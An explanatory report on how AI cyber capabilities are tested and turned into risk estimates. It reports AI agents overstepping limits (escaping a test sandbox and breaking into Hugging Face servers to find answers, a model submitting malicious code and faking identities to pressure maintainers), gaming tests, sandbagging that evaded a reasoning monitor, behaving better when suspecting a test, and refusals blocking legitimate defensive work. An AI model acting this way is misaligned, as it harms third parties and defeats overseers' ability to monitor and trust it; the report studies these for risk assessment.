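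Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 14 million | 20% |
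| 50 million | 30% |

Suppose the developer's rules require stronger protections when a model scores 20%. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens will report that the model is below the threshold, although an attacker could get it past the threshold by spending 40% more. The extra cost is modest for a single attempt. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The total cost of testing is higher because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

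Even 50 million tokens may be too few. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models' results on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles, with five attempts per puzzle. All ten models were still improving at that limit. The models could submit answers repeatedly and learned whether they had solved the puzzle. This is more generous than many tests, but a real attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

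Small token budgets understate a model's ability most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a real intrusion is a long task. No model completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens.

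The token budget also changes estimates of a model's 80% time horizon. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The upward trend in time horizons for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI's earlier estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget.

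Giving a model more tokens does not always raise its score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag puzzles. A much larger budget barely improved its success rate, so running out of tokens does not prove that a model was close to succeeding. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that nearly doubling an already large budget raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming, by only 0.3 percentage points.

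Defensive work may also depend less on budget than attack work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending. But on BOTS v1, a defensive test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest using roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models. If this pattern holds more widely, tests with small budgets will understate attack skill more than defence skill and make a model look safer than it is.

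Test limits can also distort comparisons between models. On OpenAI's set of 20 recent flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 5.5%, which OpenAI attributes to the test's limit of 300 turns. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's first score but only 3.4 times its second, so the turn limit made the gap between the two models look about twice as large.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. It includes both the budget and the instructions, though instructions sometimes make only a small difference. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5's average rose from 10.44 to 10.75 flags out of 16 when the testing software prompted the model to keep trying after it stopped early.

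Human guidance could make a larger difference. In OpenAI's attacks on real software, experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. People do both in ordinary security research. The results therefore probably understate what a skilled attacker could do with Astra.

### Refusals and deliberate failure

A model that refuses a task scores nothing on it, even if it could have done it. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but extra safeguards, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On most of Anthropic's products, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when an attempt is flagged, so a cyber test of Fable 5 there would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

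Developers switch safeguards off for capability tests because a low score could otherwise mean either that the model was weak or that the safeguards had worked, and only a weak model would stay harmless if the safeguards failed. Testing the safeguards is a separate job. Anthropic regards the underlying model's ability as the most relevant to its risk assessment, and some vetted customers use the model without those safeguards. An attacker might also find a way around the safeguards, or steal the model's files and remove them.

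Switching off the classifiers does not remove refusals that the developer has trained into the model, and these can affect its score considerably. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63.3% when refusals and incomplete answers counted as wrong, and 90.0% when they counted as right. OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a warning sign, so the counting rule determined whether Astra was well below or well above that threshold. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. It also tests some abilities on a version of the model trained not to refuse.

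A model might also do badly on purpose. Recognising that it was being tested would help it do so, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often shows signs of this recognition, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide deliberate failure when instructed to. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

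Both models were following instructions, so the experiment shows that they can fail deliberately but not that they are inclined to. These results show no sign that Astra held back in its cyber tests, and it could not have done so on ExploitBench, where its score was perfect. The finding matters more for a future model with surprisingly low scores, because its developer could not easily rule out deliberate failure.

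### When every model gets top marks

Saturation can also cause a test to understate a model's ability, because a top score sets only a lower limit on that ability. The longest tasks in AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks would take an expert up to 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on them nearly every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could put a rough lower limit on the models' time horizons but had little basis for an upper one.

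Developers usually stop using a saturated test. Anthropic no longer runs Cybench on its strongest models. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, which it had used to judge whether a model reached High, the lower of the two danger levels in its rules.

Retiring a test creates a problem for any threshold that depends on it. Suppose a developer's rules treat a score of 80% on a test as a sign of the lower danger level. Once every new model scores 98%, the test still shows that they have passed that level, but it doesn't show when they are approaching the next one. The developer then needs harder tests and new warning scores, and may have to choose them when it already has a finished model it wants to release. Outsiders may reasonably wonder whether the desire to release influenced the choice. Running the old test alongside its replacement for one or two models would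 help, because people could see how their scores compare.

A replacement test can also saturate immediately. OpenAI adopted ExploitBench, among other tests, for Astra, and the model scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Another replacement, Sandbox Bench, is not yet saturated. Astra solved ten of its 22 challenges, which are based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its models, and Sol solved one.

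### One success against many failures

If a model breaks into a fully updated browser without help, it has the ability to do so, provided testers confirm that the success was real, for example by checking that the browser had all its normal defences. Failures on other tests don't change this. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out.

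Chance alone can produce a long run of failures. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts with the same model will almost certainly succeed at least once. At the $10 per attempt that AISI paid on its puzzles, these would cost about $1,000.

A failed test can be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, but Mythos 5 did not, even though it is slightly stronger on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. AISI drew no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability to attack such systems. AISI found that newer models do get worse at some tasks, roughly 10 to 30% of them depending on the test.

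A failure is better evidence that a model can't do a task when testers have repeated the task, removed refusals, supplied good tools and raised the budget until the results stopped improving. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress levelled off well before it ran out of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. AISI is now trying to work out how large a budget has to be before a failure is informative.

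Without such a check, a test can understate danger, as two sets of results for Astra show. Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, and it broke into the official release of a browser and gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system. The extra resources may not fully explain the difference, because the targets may also have differed. But a developer that had seen only Irregular's results could have wrongly concluded that Astra couldn't break into hardened systems. The same difficulty is why OpenAI wrote in August that it "cannot rule out" the highest danger level for Astra. To rule it out, OpenAI would have needed failures that nobody could blame on the test.

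## From test scores to an estimate of harm

An accurate test score shows what a model can do, but harm also depends on who uses the model, what they want and what has held them back so far. Developers therefore combine scores with a *threat model*, which describes an attacker, their goal, the steps to reach it and the step that is hardest today. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* quotes OpenAI describing this work as a search for the bottlenecks that different attackers face and the help a model might give them.

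### The hardest step

Suppose a gang wants a ransom from a dental practice. It must break into the network, reach the server that holds the patient records, copy the records, lock the originals and collect the money. The gang breaks in one time in ten and completes each of the other four steps nine times in ten. Its chance of getting a ransom is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7%.

| What a model improves | Chance of breaking in | Chance of each other step | Chance of a ransom |
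|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 90% | 7% |
| The four easier steps | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Only breaking in | 50% | 90% | 33% |

A model that does the four easier steps perfectly, and gets top scores on tests of them, helps this gang only a little. The gang becomes five times as successful if a model helps it break in on half of its attempts.

Musheno's essay for CSIS defines a dangerous capability roughly as one that removes or clearly loosens a constraint that has so far kept a plausible attacker from doing harm. The danger is significant if many more people can then cause the harm, or can cause it much faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with less risk of discovery.

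The same skill can therefore help one attacker much more than another. Musheno compares an attacker's money, contacts and expertise to a ladder with missing rungs, some of which AI can supply. An intelligence agency that employs its own exploit writers may gain little from a model that writes exploits. A gang that lacks only an exploit writer may gain a lot, while a teenager who has no way to collect a ransom may still fail.

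Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) divides typical attacks into phases. To find the hardest phases, it uses records of real breaches from the security firm Mandiant and experts' estimates of what each phase cost in past attacks. Testers can then concentrate on the expensive phases, where help from AI would make the most difference.

OpenAI works backwards from the worst outcomes. The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra describes three catastrophes that the company wants to prevent:

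- an exploit for widely used software that can spread from machine to machine by itself, as WannaCry did
- the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- a major break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars

For each one, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort needed to find flaws, write reliable exploits, link the steps of an attack and keep an intrusion going. It considers both small groups and well-funded ones. It also looks at whole campaigns, because a user can spread an attack over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. OpenAI leaves some of its analysis out of the public version because the details could help attackers, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

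### What the model adds

*Uplift* is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do without it. The most direct way to measure it is a trial in which only some participants have the model. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one with 40 penetration testers, people who attack systems with the owner's permission. They paired the testers mainly by experience and gave an AI agent to one randomly chosen tester in each pair. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Testers could reach only the outer part of the network directly, so they had to find a way from there to the internal machines.

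The agent consisted of Anthropic's Claude Code software running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues also let it attack the network alone. Testers earned between one and eight points for each security problem they demonstrated, depending on its severity.

| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
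| Average number of problems found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something out of bounds | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The size of the uplift depends on the measure. AI raised the average score about two and a half times, but it more than quadrupled the number of testers who got into the internal network. In its single run without a human, the AI did not get in, although it scored higher than the average of either group. A developer that tested only the AI could have concluded that the internal network was safe from it and missed how much it helped people. One run is weak evidence, though, and GPT-6 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardest test network by itself.

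AI helped some testers more than others. The highest score in the trial, 158, went to a tester without AI, while the best tester with AI scored 135. Some of the most serious problems turned up only in the group without AI.

The trial compared AI with no AI, which is the wrong comparison for most release decisions in 2026. A criminal can already download an open-weight model, so a company deciding whether to release a stronger one needs to know how much more the criminal could do with it than with the free one. Musheno likewise argues that tests should compare a model with the tools an attacker already has.

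Uplift is also a poor measure when the attacker leaves nearly all the work to the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats this as a separate "autonomy" risk, in which AI runs the attack from first exploration to final goal. A more useful measure here is *cost per success*, the total spent, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. With Mythos Preview, three attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total and led to code execution on 18 of them, or about $1,400 per success.

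Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success across its tests was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. An attacker with a fixed budget could then expect about three times as many successes. A lower cost also puts smaller victims at risk. If a dental practice would pay at most $5,000, an attack that needs $10,000 of an expert's time would lose money, but one that costs $1,000 could be profitable.

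The number of people able to attack matters for a similar reason. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing that limit. The paper also cites the International Monetary Fund's 2024 finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Much of that increase came before AI could substantially help attackers, so the finding shows how large the losses already were but is weak evidence of AI's contribution.

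Speed and scale can increase harm even if no new people become attackers. A gang that writes an exploit in a day instead of a month can reach many more victims before they install the fix. It can also run many copies of a model at once to carry out more intrusions than its members could manage themselves.

### A ransomware estimate and its weakest assumption

Some researchers combine these measures into a single figure for expected harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The numbers below are invented to show how this works:

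| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 24 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | × 1.25 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $72 million | × 3.6 |

No single factor rises by more than 60%, but together they multiply the harm by 3.6. A developer that looked at only one factor would badly underestimate the harm.

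Murray and colleagues' most carefully studied case is ransomware against small companies. Its main inputs were:

| Input | What Murray and colleagues used |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A group at the third of five skill levels |
| Method | Break in through software that faces the internet, then steal and lock the data |
| Harm without AI | Past data on attacks, checked by a security expert |
| AI's ability in 2025 | 55% on Cybench (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 12.5% on BountyBench, a test built on real flaws (OpenAI's o3) |
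| AI's ability in future | Able to do every task in both tests |
| Effect of AI | Estimates from nine security experts |
| Access to AI | Complete, for every attacker |

The experts estimated what the test results would mean for real attacks, such as how many groups would attempt this kind of ransomware if AI could solve a particular Cybench task and every easier one. Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed the results with the others and then guessed again. To show how uncertain the total was, a computer repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks, the kind of probability model behind this calculation.

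The experts expected AI to increase the harm at both levels of ability, but they disagreed widely about the number of attackers and the damage. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer however difficult the task was.

Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates, playing five different security experts. Its estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so if two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about eleven times lower. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm was more than ten times the model's.

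For the other eight kinds of attack, the estimates of AI's effect came only from the simulated experts, with one human checking for implausible answers. In two cases, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm was lower with the AI of 2025 than without it. According to the simulated experts, AI might mislead or slow down these attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute the result to the simulated experts narrowing the range of possible outcomes, which lowered the average. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

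For a release decision, the weakest assumption is that every attacker has complete access to the model. This is realistic for an open-weight model, but a company that restricts access is trying to make it false. Suppose that in the invented example only a tenth of attackers get the model and the rest work without it. Expected harm is then 0.9 × $20 million + 0.1 × $72 million = $25.2 million. The model now increases expected harm by 26% instead of 260%, although its abilities are the same. The increase would be larger if the attackers who got access were the most skilled, which is plausible because they are the best at getting around restrictions.

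The estimate also depends on the baseline, which for Murray and colleagues is a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. If freely available models had already raised the harm in the example to $60 million, a new model that raised it to $72 million would add only 20%. Models have also partly reached the future level of ability, since the strongest models of 2026 do so well on Cybench that Anthropic no longer uses it to test them.

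### Evidence from real attacks

Records of real attacks could show whether such estimates are realistic. Murray and colleagues cite cases from 2025 in which AI meaningfully helped attackers, from low-skilled criminals writing more convincing phishing emails to state groups developing more advanced malware. These cases fit their estimate that the AI of 2025 helped amateur phishing more than any of the other eight kinds of attack, although that estimate came from simulated experts and may already reflect similar cases.

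Google DeepMind's framework counts observed uses of AI by phase of attack and examines in more detail reconnaissance, when attackers gather information about a target. These counts show where attackers are trying AI, but not how many of the attacks would have succeeded without it.

The records also omit many attacks. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims may hide a break-in to protect their reputation or never notice it. A count of known attacks therefore gives little idea of the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is one of the four factors in the calculation. Ransom payments also vary so much from year to year that a 25% rise in the damage per attack might have nothing to do with AI.

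### When the model attacks without permission

All the estimates above assume that a person wants the attack to happen. OpenAI also assesses the risk that a model breaks into a system that nobody authorised it to access.

Small oversteps are already common in security work. In Yu and colleagues' trial, testers with AI made 505 attempts on out-of-bounds targets, compared with eight by testers without it. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the problem was widespread even without them. Yu and colleagues also surveyed people with penetration-testing experience. Of the 60 who usually give AI a whole goal to pursue, 26 listed straying out of bounds among their most frequent problems, compared with one of the 18 who use it for small tasks.

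A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The usual safeguards were off, and the test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found an unknown flaw in supporting software and got online. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

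According to the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). In threat-model terms, the agents were the attackers and their goal was a good test score.

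The test gave the agents a reason to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some models for similar shortcuts, such as copying a hidden answer, and this behaviour had become more common.

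OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages and reached the internet without permission. In late June, an alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded the supporting software, which stopped working. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests within days. Musheno criticises the company for patching the immediate problem and carrying on. These incidents were evidence about the models' behaviour as well as flaws in the software, and could have led OpenAI to raise its estimate of the risk.

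OpenAI changed its assessment because of the incident. Its report now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that the attackers' attention limits how much they can do at once. OpenAI's assessment of Astra covers unauthorised attacks during development as well as after release.

OpenAI also built a new test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI reported in September that Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI warns that an absence of failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

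In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Expected harm also depends on how much damage each incident can do. If Astra misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much damage each time, its expected harm is 50% higher than Sol's.

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake online identities to pressure the project into accepting the code, according to a news article posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). The institute says no harm resulted. The same article reports that a model in development at Meta broke into another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test incorrectly.

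*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI later replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI questioned the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A developer that only questioned the model about its values would have underestimated the risk.

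Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It therefore treated the incident as evidence about the model's character as well as a failure of the test's controls. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. The lower rate may mean they are safer, or only that they behave better when they suspect a test.

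Nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from this second route to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that estimates of the risk of losing control of AI lack historical data. The known incidents at OpenAI, AISI and Meta all happened during development or testing, and at least the first two involved models without their usual safeguards. They show that a model can attack real systems unasked, but not how often a released model with its safeguards on would do so.

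## Why the skill that repairs software also helps attackers

Estimates of harm leave out what defenders lose when a developer blocks a model's attack skills. This loss can be large because attack and defence often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Take a photo viewer that crashes when a picture file gives the wrong width. The company that makes the viewer wants to repair it, and a thief wants to use the flaw to get into customers' computers. They start with the same work:

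| Step | What the defender does | Does an attacker need this step? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches the code and notices that it never checks the width | Yes |
| Check the reach | Works out whether a picture from a stranger can get to the faulty code | Yes |
| Prove | Builds a picture that crashes the viewer or takes control of it | Yes, and it must also work on other people's computers |
| Fix | Corrects the code that reads the width | No |
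| Test the fix | Opens the harmful picture again, tries variations, and checks that ordinary pictures still open | Only the variations, to get around an incomplete fix |
| Release | Sends out the new version and persuades customers to install it | No, but the new version can show where the flaw was |

OpenAI described much the same sequence when it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026, but with a final stage in which the model prepares evidence for a human reviewer.

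Defenders can't skip the proof and fix whatever a model reports. When Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 165 were not real flaws and 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. If each report took equally long to handle, a programmer who trusted the ratings would have spent more than a third of that time on reports that were not urgent.

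Sometimes the proof is a complete attack. Anthropic describes how Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The model then built an exploit that would let someone forge the certificates that identify websites, so that a fake bank site would look genuine. The exploit made it obvious that the flaw was urgent, and the maintainers have since fixed it. A criminal who had the exploit before the fix could have used it without changing it.

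Assessing a flaw that looks minor can take even more attack work. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini on Mythos's ability to combine three, four or sometimes five flaws, each of little use alone, into a serious attack. A defender who wants to know whether a small flaw matters may have to try combining it with others in the same way.

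### What a published fix reveals

A published fix can point attackers to the flaw it repairs. Carlini mentioned that Anthropic had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a server remotely. Willison searched OpenBSD's public list of fixes, found a matching entry and traced it to the changed line of code. Writing an exploit would take much more work, but a short search of public records was enough to locate a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

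*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a November report in which Google described attackers using language models and AI agents to work backwards from security fixes to the flaws they repair.

AI companies have also turned repaired flaws into attack tests. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox 147, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed them in Firefox 148. Anthropic then used the old flaws to build its Firefox 147 exploit test. The defensive work had found the flaws that an exploit writer needs as a starting point.

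### Tests of repair skill

The AI Cyber Challenge was an early large test of automated repair. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with $29.5 million in prizes, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system. The field shrank from 42 entrants to seven. Their systems had to find and fix flaws in real software without human help once the contest began.

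The contest was meant to help defenders, but its scoring rewarded work that attackers also do. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that a system earned credit for finding a flaw only if it submitted an input that triggered the flaw. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) used flaws from the contest to test repair alone. It gave each repair system the program's source code, a complete proof of the flaw and a set of tests for the program's normal functions. A high score on that test shows that a system can write a fix after someone else has found and proved the flaw, which attackers also need to do.

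*SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, reports that the systems found and fixed real flaws at scale, but that a gap persisted between what the techniques could do and how reliably the systems worked. All seven teams published their systems, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that other people could hardly use them because each depended on cloud infrastructure that closed after the contest. Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight open-source projects. Mythos Preview has since produced thousands of findings.

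*BountyBench* (2025) compared attack and repair more directly. It used 25 real systems and 40 flaws that companies had paid people for reporting. AI agents had to detect, exploit or patch flaws in these systems. They did well at exploiting and patching but struggled to detect flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. That last result is out of date, since by May 2026 Anthropic regarded finding flaws as the easy part and repairing them as the bottleneck.

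Newer tests make the repair task more realistic. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* criticised existing repair tests for covering few types of flaw and checking too little of a program's normal behaviour. With too few checks, a model could "fix" the photo viewer by making it reject half of all pictures. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), published in October, addresses both complaints. Its 250 tasks cover 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages, and each fix must block the exploit without breaking the program. Its developers have kept 150 of the tasks private, which should limit contamination.

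A model taking CWE-bench receives a codebase and a description of the attackers to expect, but is not told what the weakness is, where it is or how many places contain it. The task is hard because, as in defence generally, the model has to fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one.

A repair score of 90% leaves more risk than it seems to. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and a defender's model has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each. It fixes all ten only 35% of the time. If an attacker's model has a 50% chance of exploiting each flaw that remains, the attacker still gets in about 40% of the time, though success was almost certain before the repair. The real figure may be lower if both sides use similar models, because the attacker's model will often miss the same flaws that the defender's missed.

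Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that no agent was best for every language or every class of weakness. Agents with similar scores on a first attempt also differed widely in cost and in how much they gained from further attempts. An organisation limited to one company's model will therefore probably leave some flaws unfixed that another model would have fixed.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) pairs attack and repair tasks on 209 publicly known memory flaws and a set of cryptographic challenges. It also includes flaws that the researchers had reported privately. These had no public description or fix at the time of the test, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

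The study also stresses that a fix may stop the original exploit but fail against a different one. The photo viewer might reject the exact width used in the defender's test picture but still crash on other widths. Checking a fix properly therefore takes skill at attacking software, so people who test repair skill need it too.

### A defender's model and an attacker's model

Giving a model proof of a flaw and scoring the fix it writes comes closest to a purely defensive measure. But a high score can't show that the model is safe, because the same model may also write excellent exploits. To release a model for its repair skill alone, a developer would need one that was good at fixing flaws but bad at finding and exploiting them.

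In early 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* reported that agents were better at repairing short pieces of code than at triggering flaws in large programs, which may have made a model that could repair flaws but not exploit them seem possible. By June, the best models could trigger more than 80% of the flaws in CyberGym. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues in November that AI was "not quite as good" at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. If Cappos is right, a repair-only model is now even less likely. It would also be of limited use, because its users would need another way to find and prove the flaws.

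Specialised training doesn't cleanly separate repair skills from attack skills either. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for advanced security work. The specialised model was better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but Sol did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A developer could not tell from these scores which model to give to defenders.

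OpenAI's experts used GPT-6 Astra both to attack software and to repair it. After the model broke into a browser and an operating system in its danger tests, they asked it to write reports and fixes for the flaws it had used, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. Using the same exploits on someone else's computer without permission would have been a crime. Developers can't tell from a test score who owns the target or what the user intends, so they need other ways to distinguish repair from attack.

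### What the default settings cost defenders

OpenAI has published figures that show where it draws that line. Its trusted-access programme, Daybreak, has a tier called Daybreak Blue for most defenders and one called Daybreak Red for advanced work such as exploit development. With Daybreak Blue, both Sol and Astra completed 100% of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. The two kinds of work nearest to a real attack depended much more on the user's access:

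| Task | Sol, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Carry out authorised attack testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The default figures are low because of the safeguards, not weak skill. OpenAI designed these tasks to check whether its safeguards interfere with useful defensive work.

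Suppose a hospital's security team has 50 findings that a model rates as serious, and the team asks Astra for a proof of each. It gets about one proof with the default settings and 46 with Daybreak Blue. If the findings are as reliable as Mythos Preview's were, about 31 of the 50 are truly serious. With default access, the team must work out which ones by hand, whereas with Daybreak Blue it can start on the fixes.

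The loss is greatest for defenders who can't easily pass the vetting. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cyber abilities in stages, first to a group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue. Individuals must verify their identity and turn on extra account security. A bank can assign someone to handle this, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software at weekends may never apply. OpenAI also blocks users outside the programme from searching for flaws on a large scale, although a volunteer with a lot of old code might need to do so.

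Daybreak Blue also limits help with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login. In OpenAI's separate test of these requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI therefore splits the "prove" step in two. Most vetted defenders can get help showing that one flaw is exploitable, but usually not that several minor flaws add up to a major one.

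Even the specialised models have frustrated legitimate users. The previous one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3% of the advanced requests, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, an early user of its successor, reported that the new model finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. His account is a customer testimonial on OpenAI's site, not a neutral measure, but it gives an idea of what users can lose when a model refuses.

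### The case for wide access and the case for limited access

People who favour wide access point to how many defenders there are. Software is spread across millions of organisations, and the people who know a program best are usually those who maintain it. OpenAI argues for giving strong models to trusted defenders everywhere before attackers use AI on a large scale. Anthropic, which was more restrictive with Mythos Preview, partly agrees. In June 2026 it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities.

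Those who favour limited access put more weight on timing. If everyone receives a model on the same day, attackers can start using old flaws at once, while defenders still have to write, test and install the fixes. If trusted defenders get it first, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers have the model. Willison, who had no part in Anthropic's programme, accepted this argument in April. He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, but thought the risk credible enough to justify giving trusted teams extra time.

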